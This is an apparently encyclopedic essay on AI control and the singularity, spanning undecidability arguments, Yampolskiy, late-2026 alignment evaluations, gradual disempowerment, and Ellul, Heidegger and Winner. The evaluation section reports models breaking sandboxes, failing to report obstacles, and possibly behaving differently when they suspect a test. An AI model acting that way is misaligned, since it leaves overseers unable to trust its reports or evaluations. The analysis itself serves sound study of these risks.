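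People could also build only AI that is certain to stop, as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes. An ordinary neural network meets this condition because it does a fixed amount of computation for each output. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that one could then in principle test every possible input. This is infeasible in practice, since even a 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues also propose a more practical design, which checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. An AI agent runs such a network in a loop, which might never end, so they would also limit the number of steps.

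This filter needs a "judge", a function that correctly identifies acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues admit that defining one is the main difficulty. Whether medical advice does harm, for example, depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the judge would have to predict a good deal about the world. They also acknowledge that a system guaranteed to stop may still be unsafe.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language and detailed information about the world. CSER replies that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. This would make the AI less useful, since today's coding agents are useful largely because they run programs they have just written. But a time limit on each program would make every run stop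 without restricting what the program is about.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, to argue that no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024) disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that the theorem doesn't apply because intelligence also depends on speed. A chatbot that took a year over each reply would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same replies at once. Fox thinks containment also depends on how a machine computes, so whether it is decidable remains an open question, though he expects that it isn't. He accepts the result about harm if harm depends only on a program's outputs.

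So the theorem does not establish the fourth premise. It rules out only a test that is both universal and infallible, and engineers have no such test for bridges or aircraft either. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people would have to accept an error rate that could be very small but never zero.

### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise. Yampolskiy argues that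 literal obedience is unsafe, but that the more a machine relies on its own judgement to keep people safe, the less they control it. He believes no point on this scale gives people both full safety and full control.

He adds the paradox that a perfectly obedient machine can't comply with an order to disobey, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. He combines this with arguments that people can't fully predict, explain or verify the behaviour of a more intelligent system, and he puts the burden of proof on those who believe control is possible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in ways that people can't predict.

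The paradox shows that nothing can obey every possible order, but the same is true of soldiers and clerks, and people still direct them well enough. Most of the impossibility results have the same limitation because they concern perfect control. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without perfect prediction, and Melo and colleagues stress that people can still build particular systems with proven properties without a general test. The car example is more persuasive because it describes a real trade-off, but a passenger who can cancel the trip to the gym has given up less control.

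Yampolskiy's concern about small failure rates is harder to dismiss. If a safeguard fails on average once in a million days of operation and a thousand systems run all year, the chance of at least one failure is about 31%. That risk would be acceptable for most technologies, because people repair the damage and improve the design. It would be unacceptable if a single failure were irreversible. Whether a failure would be irreversible depends on the first premise, that a superintelligence could overcome all opposition.

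### The alignment evaluations of late 2026

Evaluations of current models provide some evidence about safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In a test environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, the model used outside resources in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

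These results count against the idea that safeguards must get worse as models become more capable. However, the models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

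Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, it will misbehave in less than 2% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary tasks, it will misbehave in about 18% of those. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, and a model can notice a test without acting differently, but low rates of misbehaviour in tests can't rule it out. Bostrom gave a related warning in 2012 against relying on a machine that cooperates only because cooperation currently serves its goals. Even safeguards that work on today's models might not work on a superintelligence.

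### Loss of control without an explosion

Some writers have tried to show that, even without an intelligence explosion, AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad welcomes these attempts but thinks they have more to prove. He discusses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 argument, in which AI systems rely on more ordinary sources of power, such as money, coordination and social influence. Thorstad replies that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so it is not enough to show that AI could cause financial disasters or misfire weapons.

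He also argues that if the threat is distant, research on today's systems may be of little use, just as safety methods for older rule-based programs would be for modern neural networks. Later generations would be richer and better informed, and might be better able to deal with the threat. This objection is somewhat weaker now than when he published it in 2024, because developers now give capable AI agents real work and are already studying loss of control in the systems they sell.

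Thorstad's comparison with nuclear weapons sets a higher standard than loss of control requires, since AI systems could meet the Safety Report's definition without being able to destroy humanity. If hospitals, banks and power grids all depended on AI systems that nobody could correct, switching those systems off might do more damage than leaving them on, even if none was more intelligent than a person.

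Such an argument doesn't require a singleton with superpowers, but it needs other premises instead. Its proponents have to explain why people would become so dependent on AI without keeping a fallback, such as the emergency generators in hospitals. If many systems are involved, proponents also have to explain why the systems would fail together, or why people couldn't use those that still worked to restrain the others. The answers depend largely on how institutions behave and could differ between industries or countries.

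## Technology out of control in earlier philosophy

Long before AI was a concern, philosophers worried about systems that people depend on but cannot control. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner traced nearly two centuries of writing on the idea that technology follows its own course, including work by Ralph Waldo Emerson, Mark Twain and the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who compared the spread of technical civilisation to a biological process. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered this idea as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime.

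The name *autonomous technology* takes the word *autonomous* from moral philosophy. Immanuel Kant called the will autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when something outside governs it. Winner observes that the outside law governing technology ought to be human will. Anyone who calls technology autonomous is therefore denying that human will governs it.

### Four views of a snowmobile

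In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the north of Finland, began to use snowmobiles in place of dog sledges and skis. Winner retells the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's account of the changes that followed, none of which the Skolts had chosen. Herders had spent their winters close to the reindeer. With snowmobiles they could round them up in a single operation, so they gave up winter herding, and the tame animals went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines, sold their animals and dropped out of herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

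*Instrumentalism* is the view that technology is a neutral tool and only the purposes people use it for can be good or bad. An instrumentalist would say that the Skolts wanted faster roundups and got them, along with side effects they might have managed better. *Substantivism* is the opposing view that technology carries and imposes values of its own. A substantivist would say that the snowmobile brought a preference for speed and cash over closeness to the animals, whatever its owner wanted.

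*Technological determinism* is the view that changes in technology determine changes in society. A determinist would say that the snowmobile's arrival made inequality inevitable. The thesis of *autonomous technology* is that technology as a whole develops by its own logic and not by human choice. On this view, neither the Skolts nor the manufacturer directed the process that brought the snowmobile to Finland.

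Technological determinism is the view that technology transforms society in ways nobody can resist, and technological autonomy is the view that it develops beyond anyone's control. Either could be true without the other. Technology might transform society irresistibly even if a dictator personally approved every invention, and it might develop beyond anyone's control yet affect each society differently. According to Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), the early philosophers of technology tended to hold both views, as do many optimists who think progress is inevitable. Substantivism is compatible with human control, since people could choose among technologies that carry different values.

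Wha-Chul Son's encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology* uses the terms differently. There, determinism includes the claim that technology follows a fixed path, which believers in autonomous technology need not accept. Son compares technology as they see it to biological evolution, which nobody directs but which could have turned out differently.

### Ellul's self-augmenting technique

The French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul gave the fullest argument that technology is autonomous in *La Technique* (1954), translated in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. For Ellul, a technique is any consistent method for reaching an end, such as striking a flint to make a spark. Modern technique is the totality of rational methods that aim at absolute efficiency in every field of human activity. It includes accounting, advertising and police work as well as assembly lines. *Confronting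 the Technological Society*, published in The New Atlantis, adds the example of standardised school tests, which lead teachers and officials to concentrate on improving the scores and lose sight of what education is for.

Heystee (2023) explains in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* that, for Ellul, techniques in earlier societies were few, local and slow to spread, and people fitted them into their way of life. This changed around 1800, when several conditions happened to coincide. Technical experience had accumulated for centuries, the population was growing, the economy was favourable, traditional social groups had loosened, and people had formed a clear intention to exploit techniques wherever they could.

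From then on, Ellul argues, the process has sustained itself. When people judge methods by measured efficiency, they can calculate which is best, and they have no more to decide than whether 4 is greater than 3. Each successful method then creates problems that only further methods can solve. Factories produced more goods than people nearby could buy, so merchants needed new commercial methods. Workers and customers moved to the cities, which then needed urban planning, and mass entertainment to make life tolerable. Because one advance tends to raise problems or open possibilities in several fields, the growth accelerates. It follows the arithmetic of a chain reaction, as in Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion, but does not require anyone to become more intelligent.

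The techniques also come to depend on one another, so people cannot remove the harmful ones and keep the rest. Ellul concludes that the existing state of technique, rather than politics, economics or morality, largely determines what comes next. Winner quotes Ellul's claim that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

Ellul used nuclear energy as his example of inseparable techniques. He held that researchers had to develop the atomic bomb before they could develop peaceful nuclear power, because the bomb posed simpler technical problems. The history doesn't really support him. Physicists ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test. Bombs came before power stations largely because governments were at war and paid for bombs.

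The claim that calculation leaves nothing to decide is also doubtful. A cargo ship that sails at half speed burns far less fuel on a voyage but takes twice as long. Nobody can calculate the most efficient speed without first deciding how much fuel a saved day is worth. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, offer a weaker reading that avoids some of this difficulty. They treat efficiency as the value people appeal to when they justify a technology, even though many technologies turn out to be inefficient or fail.

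Ellul was less of a fatalist than his argument suggests. In the foreword he describes his account as an extrapolation of what will happen if people do not assert themselves, and says that events may prove it false. He later recommended an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they can. According to The New Atlantis, he also wrote theological books about freedom and hope as a counterweight to his sociological ones, and complained that hardly anyone read the two together.

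### Heidegger and the world as a stock of resources

Martin Heidegger published *The Question Concerning Technology* in the same year as Ellul's book. His claim is about how things appear to people, though critics often group him with Ellul. He wrote that the Rhine appears to the engineers of a hydroelectric plant as a supplier of water pressure. A traditional windmill uses the wind as it comes and doesn't store its energy, whereas modern technology requires nature to deliver energy that people can extract, store and send wherever they want.

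Heidegger called modern technology's way of revealing the world *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". Under it, things appear as *Bestand*, or "standing reserve", a stock kept ready for use. A forest appears as timber, and an airliner on a runway appears as transport capacity. People appear as stock too, as when a company calls its staff "human resources".

On this account, people lose something even if every machine obeys them. Nobody decided to see the world as a stock of resources, and a plan to control technology better would treat technology itself as one more resource to manage. Heidegger also wrote, in a passage that Winner quotes from *Discourse on Thinking*, that technology would advance faster and faster and that its forces had long since outgrown people's capacity for decision. This claim about acceleration is separate from the one about revealing, because people could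 still see the Rhine as a power supply even if all invention stopped.

Ellul denied any debt to Heidegger. He disliked Heidegger's abstract language and thought his politics, which included support for the Nazis, disqualified him as a guide to the modern world. The two also explained modern technique differently. For Heidegger, as Heystee puts it, modern technique is the final expression of a destiny thousands of years long, whereas for Ellul it arose by coincidence.

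Heidegger's claim is hard to test because it is not obvious what would count against it. Medieval millers dammed rivers and stored the water, and a modern forester can see a wood both as timber and as a place to walk. To answer such examples, Heidegger has to say that seeing things as resources tends to crowd out other ways of seeing them. That is plausible for a plantation or a factory farm, but much less so for a national park.

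### Winner's drift

Winner wanted to explain how technology could seem autonomous without supposing that machines have a hidden force or will. He describes a process he calls *technological drift*, in which people develop many technologies for narrow purposes and these interact in ways that nobody anticipated. He quotes the Athenian lawgiver Solon, who had already warned in the sixth century BC that nobody can tell how a thing will end once someone has begun it.

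Winner thinks modern societies have also become willing to be surprised by technology. He writes that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the people who introduce a technology rarely plan to prevent them. They expect every important invention to do more than its makers had in mind, and they call these surprises, taken together, progress. Winner calls this pattern a "voluntary determinism". It also weakens democratic politics, which relies on people organising to defend their interests. The Skolt families who lost their herds could not have campaigned against the snowmobile in advance, because they did not know they would lose out.

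Once a technology is in use, people come to depend on whatever it needs. Cars are of little use without roads, fuel and mechanics, so a society that wants cars has to supply these too. Winner calls such demands the *technological imperative*. People may also adjust their ends to suit the available means, which he calls *reverse adaptation*. For example, people who wanted to get around come to want to own a car, and people who pride themselves on how many words a minute they can read treat a measure of efficiency as a purpose.

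In very large systems, even the people nominally in charge may be unable to intervene. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered the German army to mobilise, then heard that Britain might keep France neutral and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to turn the whole army towards Russia. Moltke replied that it could not be done. Each army corps needed 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies, so the army's forty corps needed about 11,200, all on a fixed timetable. Winner notes evidence that the plan could have been halted. But the Kaiser did not understand the system well enough to know this, so he could not make use of his authority.

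Winner saw a similar danger in computing. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer who sets up an evolving program need not fully understand what it will do, and so does not bear full responsibility for the results. Winner asked what would stop such a program "from developing a lethal edge", and answered that the programmer certainly could not.

Even so, Winner thinks technology is only partly autonomous. He compares it to the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, who begins harmless and articulate but turns to murder after his maker abandons him and refuses to find him a place among people. Winner sees technology as likewise unfinished and neglected by its makers, so people can still take responsibility for it and rebuild it.

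### Is technique anything more than an abstraction?

Ellul often writes as if technique had wishes of its own, and his critics reply that only people want things. Seymour Melman, who studied the American defence industry, objected to describing people as being in the grip of their weapons because it draws attention away from those who order the weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. The philosopher Albert Borgmann complained that Ellul uses technology to explain everything while leaving technique itself unexplained.

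Heystee replies that Ellul's wording is a figure of speech. Technique exists only in what people do and what their machines carry out. This is a fair reply, since people also say that inflation eats up savings without meaning it literally. But Ellul's defenders must then restate his claims in terms of what people do. For example, they might say that a factory owner adopts a cheaper method because her competitors will otherwise undercut her, they adopt it because she has, and soon no one can afford the old one. This explains well why nobody is in control, but it makes competition the cause. Competition is an economic condition, and Ellul had argued that economic conditions were secondary.

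The philosopher David Roden restates the theory more thoroughly in *In and Out of Control*. He notes that Ellul, unlike Heidegger, gives a naturalistic account, based on ordinary causes and conditions. Roden divides this account into a theory of what technique essentially is, the pursuit of efficiency, and a theory of the conditions under which it becomes autonomous. He argues that the two conflict, because techniques can spread out of control only if people can copy them from one setting to another, where they may serve different purposes. A technique that can be copied in this way is not tied to any one set of values. Double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, works as well for a charity as for an arms dealer.

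Roden therefore keeps the theory that technology is autonomous but drops substantivism, which Ellul had combined with it. Technical processes may augment themselves and escape control much as Ellul describes, but it does not follow that they impose efficiency, or any other particular value, on everyone. Without substantivism, the theory is easier to believe and less gloomy, because a process that nobody controls could still leave people with a wide choice of ways to live.

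### Whether societies steer their technologies

People's success in changing the course of technology seems to count against the claim that it is autonomous. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) drew attention to the harm done by pesticides, campaigners in the United States won an environmental agency and laws for clean air and water. Hanks and Hanks reply that Ellul can accept such victories, because the particular technologies people adopt depend on many accidents, but the wider tendency continues. Power companies, for example, responded to acid rain by fitting their chimneys with scrubbers, which are another technology.

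Hanks and Hanks also discuss Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms for a time because guns undermined the position of the samurai. Japan resumed arms production in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers seemed a threat. Hanks and Hanks read this as a retreat within a general advance. The case also shows that armed rivals make retreat difficult, since Japan managed without guns only while it was isolated. Military competition therefore explains the case at least as well as any inner necessity of technique.

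The supersonic airliner is a harder case for Ellul. Winner quotes an enthusiast of the time who was certain that there would be supersonic transports, then "Super SST's" and "Super-Super SST's", because mankind would never be satisfied with the Boeing 747. Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971. Concorde, the Anglo-French aircraft, flew until 2003, and passengers had no supersonic successor for more than two decades afterwards. A defender of Ellul could say that technique itself ruled out supersonic flight because it was inefficient. But if Ellul's theory fits both the technologies that people adopt and those that they abandon, it is hard to see what could refute it. An early reviewer likewise complained that the thesis was largely true by definition.

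Since about 1980 most philosophers of technology have turned from technology in general to particular technologies and the interests that shape them. Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) contributed to this change by arguing that designs can favour some people over others. His examples include the huge plazas that American universities built to defuse student demonstrations. In the same decade the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle. In the nineteenth century a model with a very large front wheel competed with the design that later became standard. They argued that the modern design won because people came to think of the bicycle as transport rather than sport, not because of any internal drive for efficiency.

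Son answers that the bicycle is irrelevant because Ellul was writing about the whole system of technologies, not the next step in any one of them. Nobody has a plan for the whole system, even if somebody designed every part. The distinction is real, but Son still needs a reason to think that people who can redirect each technology cannot redirect many of them. Two such reasons are competition and the dependence of technologies on one another. *Technique and Control*, a book about Ellul's social theory, concedes that he tends to play down the role of governments and companies. The American military paid for an early electronic computer because it needed to aim its artillery, and later for the network that became the internet.

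Van de Poel prefers an intermediate view, in which technology and society shape each other. People can influence a technology, but some features become very hard to change once industries, laws and habits have grown up around them. He cites the dilemma of control, which David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what its effects will be, and by the time they know, it is no longer easy to change. This dilemma accounts for much of what Ellul and Winner observed without assuming that the system has a direction of its own. It also suggests introducing technologies slowly and on a small scale, so that people can learn before they commit themselves.

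### The older theme and the AI singularity

The table sets the three older accounts beside the singularity as Vinge feared it.

| | What escapes control | When | How | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul | All rational methods taken together | Already, since the nineteenth century | Each technique creates problems that call for more | No, though people take part willingly |
| Heidegger | The way the world appears to people | Already | People come to see everything as a resource | No |
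| Winner | Large systems and their combined effects | Already, but only in part | Drift, dependence and reverse adaptation | No, though people welcome the surprises as progress |
| Vinge's singularity | Superhuman minds, such as AI systems | In the future | Machines design better machines | Not their builders, but perhaps the machines |

Heystee argues that people who warn about AI are wrong about where the danger lies and when it arises. By "out of control" Heystee means acting against human interests or purposes, with no obvious way to restore control. Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, which warns of extinction from AI, assume that there will be an identifiable machine to confine or reprogram, that developers can still choose a safer path, and that the danger lies ahead. If Ellul is right, all three assumptions are false, because the pursuit of efficiency is already out of control and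 the whole of society takes part in it, so there is no machine to switch off.

Heystee does not call technique "rogue", since a rogue machine would work against people's conscious wishes, whereas schools, employers and advertisers teach people to want what technique can supply. This makes the charge harder to prove, because showing that the results are against people's interests then requires some standard other than their wishes. Heystee answers that people did not freely choose these wishes, but that is true of most wishes in any society, including those with few machines.

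The argument also does not show that Bostrom is wrong to place the loss of control in the future, because people who have already lost control of technology's growth can later lose control of a particular machine. Heystee accepts that a rogue superintelligence might threaten humanity and mainly objects that talk of the future persuades people that they are in control now. The two losses of control also differ in whether they can be reversed. Ellul allowed that enough individual resistance might change society's direction, but a superintelligence able to overcome all opposition would leave no such chance.

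Ellul's theory matters more for what it implies about prevention. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines would decide against it. If technique is autonomous, people will not make that decision or will not be able to keep to it. Heystee therefore expected calls for a pause in AI research to have little effect. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies can stop for a while, but the two companies' calls for common rules suggest they doubted that one company could hold back alone for long.

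Van de Poel lists Bostrom among the pessimists who treat technology as an autonomous force, while Heystee criticises him for assuming that people still direct it. Each describes a different stage of Bostrom's argument. Before superintelligence, people can choose what to build and which goals to give it, but afterwards they may have no choice left. Kurzweil is in some ways closer to Ellul than Bostrom is. Kurzweil describes progress as a smooth curve that continues through wars and depressions without anyone directing it, although he welcomes where it leads.

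Ellul would have rejected the idea of the singularity. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) dismisses the computer-ruled city in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* as a mythological picture that will never come true, and mentions *2001* in the same connection. He adds that one cannot treat technologies as if they were human or imagine that they will develop indefinitely. In his view, people can lose control of technology even if machines have no minds and growth has limits.

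### Gradual disempowerment

Among writers on AI, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) come closest to the older theme. In *Gradual Disempowerment* they describe a passive loss of control, in which no AI system has to seize power or resist anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote, choose what to buy and speak their minds, and partly because these systems need people to run. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas have had to spread through human minds.

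If AI could do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. In an invented example, a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending, and a general strike would halve that amount, costing the government 40% of its total revenue. If AI companies came to supply 90% of the revenue and everyone else 10%, the same strike would cost only 5%, and the government could ignore it.

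Losing influence in one area makes it harder to recover in the others. Companies with few workers can lobby for laws that suit automated production, and AI-generated media can make those laws popular. A government that depends on the companies' taxes then has a strong reason to pass them. Everyone who hands a task to AI may have a good reason, and anyone who refuses may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, and perhaps eventually the resources they need to live.

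One objection is that people would notice. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, voters could ask them what was happening and what to do about it. The reply is that knowing about a problem doesn't solve it when each company or country would lose by acting alone. But governments have overcome such problems before, for instance with laws against child labour, so anyone making the argument has to explain why they would fail this time.

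Another objection is that people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and own property, and governments are careful not to offend them. Norway has drawn a large income from oil for decades and remains a democracy, but several oil-rich states that do not depend on their citizens' taxes give them little say. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on taxes that supported them, at least for some time. No existing country provides evidence of whether they would survive if citizens were also no longer needed as workers, soldiers or officials.

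A critic might also say that the owners of the AI systems would still be in control. Most of humanity would have lost control, but to an oligarchy. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the owners also compete with one another, and that those who leave more decisions to AI may outcompete those who leave fewer. The argument then applies to the owners too, but only if no owner or group of owners becomes powerful enough to stop competing.

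Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit describes it, resembles Ellul's account of technique in that many sensible local decisions add up to a result that nobody chose. The two accounts differ in what happens to people. In Ellul's, technique absorbs them, as schools and employers train them to fit the system. A typical victim is a clerk who has learned to value herself by her output. In Kulveit's account, the system no longer needs people, and the clerk's office closes because AI does the work.

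The two accounts also conflict over the present. If human purposes no longer governed technology by 1954, as Ellul held, there would be little human control left for AI to take away, whereas Kulveit and colleagues assume that people still have a good deal of influence to lose. Their claim is easier to check than Ellul's, because economists can measure the share of a country's income that goes to wages and the share of its tax revenue that comes from them. A fall in either share would not prove that people had lost political influence, but if both fell substantially and governments remained just as responsive to their citizens, the theory would be hard to defend.

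## How academic philosophy has treated the singularity

Ellul, Heidegger and Winner made loss of control a familiar theme in the philosophy of technology, but in the 45 years after Good proposed the intelligence explosion, hardly any academic philosopher wrote about it. Chalmers remarked in 2010 that the idea had not fascinated philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, although one might have expected it to. Most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

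In those years, the philosophers Lucas, Dreyfus and Searle wrote well-known attacks on the idea that a computer could match or possess a human mind. Few people on either side of that dispute asked what would follow if machines outdid their designers. Chalmers lists a handful of academics who did ask, of whom only Bostrom worked mainly in philosophy. The others were Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

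Chalmers had been a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory, and in 1996 he defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion on Australian television. He wrote nothing academic about it until the organisers of the Singularity Summit, a non-academic event in New York, invited him to speak in 2009. He suspects that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off. According to Eden, another obstacle was that the singularity's advocates disagreed even about whether it was an event or a period, so when he and his colleagues looked into the criticisms, they could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking.

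Eden's group organised sessions on the singularity at the European Conference for Computing and Philosophy, in Barcelona in July 2009 and in Munich in October 2010. Speakers applied methods from risk assessment and compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War. Eden reports that no participant thought people should ignore the risks of AI, but anyone who considered the subject worthless was unlikely to take part. The organisers concluded that the arguments had yet to be properly debated.

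### The symposium on Chalmers's article

Chalmers's article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He had presented the material that spring at a conference on consciousness in Tucson, Arizona, where he and Awret agreed that it would suit a special issue. They received enough commentaries to fill two issues, both published in 2012.

In a reply to the 26 articles, Chalmers sorted them by their writers' attitudes to the singularity. The table rearranges his count by profession. It includes 27 people because two articles had two authors each and Chalmers did not classify the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness.

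| | Think a singularity likely | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic philosophers | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI researchers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Others | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Most of the philosophers were sympathetic, but none went as far as Kurzweil or Hutter, who expect a singularity. The figures are not a representative poll of the profession, since the editors solicited many of the commentaries and the rest came from people who wanted to write about the subject. Chalmers had hoped that numbering his premises would force sceptics to say which one they rejected. This only partly worked, because just three of the seven complete sceptics discussed his arguments in detail.

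The philosophers' choice of topics is more informative than their opinions. When philosophers first wrote about the singularity in any number, they mostly left the loss of control to people in other fields. Only three of the nine wrote mainly about whether AI or a singularity would happen, while five wrote about consciousness or personal identity and one about connections with theology. The economist Hanson and the AI researchers Goertzel and Yampolskiy wrote the only three of the 26 articles that dealt mainly with how people might bring about a good outcome, the topic that includes the problem of control.

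### Books, journals and the debate since 2024

Eden and his co-editors tried to make the two sides answer each other. In 2010 they invited nearly every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject to contribute to a book, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), and then asked known critics for a short rebuttal to each essay. Critics also wrote one of the book's four parts, and several of them saw the singularity as a religious idea. Eden regards the rebuttals as the book's most distinctive contribution. They remedied a weakness of the Chalmers symposium, where a sceptic could ignore the argument under discussion.

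In 2016 Eden was still complaining that critics treated the debate about the singularity as illegitimate. An American think tank had called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for voicing concern about AI. Other critics attacked the plots of films in which robots rise up, a scenario that nearly all the academic authors in the debate reject.

A second collection, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, followed in 2017. Its first editor, the computer scientist Victor Callaghan, sat on the board of Eden's think tank, so the group involved was still fairly small. As the subtitle suggests, interest was moving from whether a singularity would happen to what might make advanced AI more or less dangerous.

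Thorstad's paper reached a different audience. *Philosophical Studies*, a general journal of analytic philosophy with no special focus on computing or consciousness, published it online in May 2024 and in print the following year. Chalmers had written because he thought academics were dismissing the singularity too quickly, whereas Thorstad, fourteen years later, thought that leading philosophers had defended it on too little evidence. He says that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", though he allows that others may disagree. A long refutation in such a journal is a sign that the idea had gained some standing, since few philosophers would refute a view that no colleague held.

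Much recent work treats the singularity as part of a larger dispute about existential risk. According to the 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, philosophy journals that used to ignore AI now publish papers on it, and people have probably written more on the ethics of AI since early 2020 than in all the years before. Thorstad and Vincent Müller, among others, have debated whether current AI is on course for a singularity. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has examined how the risk differs if superintelligence arrives gradually rather than in one jump. Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for existential risk needs two incompatible notions of intelligence, one that includes moral thinking and one that doesn't, while Leonard Dung has defended the orthogonality thesis.

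Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne respond to the charge of speculation by arguing that people who dismiss the danger rely on "survival stories" that are just as speculative as the stories of destruction. The argument has some merit. Anyone confident that humanity will survive advanced AI must think either that AI will never become powerful enough to destroy people or that something will stop it from doing so, and either belief needs support. But a person can doubt a forecast without making another one. Thorstad, for instance, can find the evidence for rapid growth insufficient without knowing where the growth will stop.

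### The singularity in the philosophy of technology

The philosophy of technology studies what technology is, how engineers work and what their products do to society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, a long survey of the field updated in 2026, does not use the word "singularity". It mentions in one sentence the concern that AI systems might get out of control and endanger human survival, citing Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

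That sentence comes from a passage on responsibility that mostly discusses a different problem, which philosophers call the "responsibility gap". If a machine that learns from experience does harm that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. This is also a problem of control, but it can arise from a single accident with a car or a weapon, even when everyone is sure they can switch the machine off.

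The singularity is nearly absent from current philosophy of technology, but one of its precursors, the idea of machines replacing humankind, has a secure place in the field's history. According to the same survey, Butler's *Erewhon* was a turning point, after which a critical attitude to technology prevailed among philosophers for about a century, and his idea that machines could replace humankind has been influential ever since.

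The explanation is probably the field's turn from technology in general to particular technologies. To philosophers who have made that turn, Kurzweil's curve of progress looks like the determinism the field has spent decades abandoning. The charge of determinism is less fair to Good's argument, which concerns one kind of machine and doesn't require technology in general to have any momentum.

### The singularity in the ethics and philosophy of AI

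The singularity is an established but contested topic in the philosophy of AI, which studies what machine intelligence is and could become, and in the ethics of AI, which studies what people should do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI includes superintelligence and existential risk as one of its ten main debates and covers it in well over a thousand words.

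*Ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Müller 2019), a public draft of the entry, made "Singularity" a top-level section, alongside a section on the ethics of machines themselves. The version published in 2020 placed it last of ten debates. By 2026 the heading was "Superintelligence & Existential Risk", and the word "singularity" appeared only in the title of a subsection.

The singularity became a more respectable subject in philosophy as the term itself became less prominent. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* noted that nobody had investigated the assumptions behind the singularity in much detail, and asked whether it was "just a 'myth'", a story about fictional AI based on human fears. The 2026 version says that the critics who called it a myth "tried to stop the discussion", and that the discussion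 has moved into the mainstream. Philosophers can now discuss dangerous AI without accepting everything that Vinge and Kurzweil meant by "singularity".

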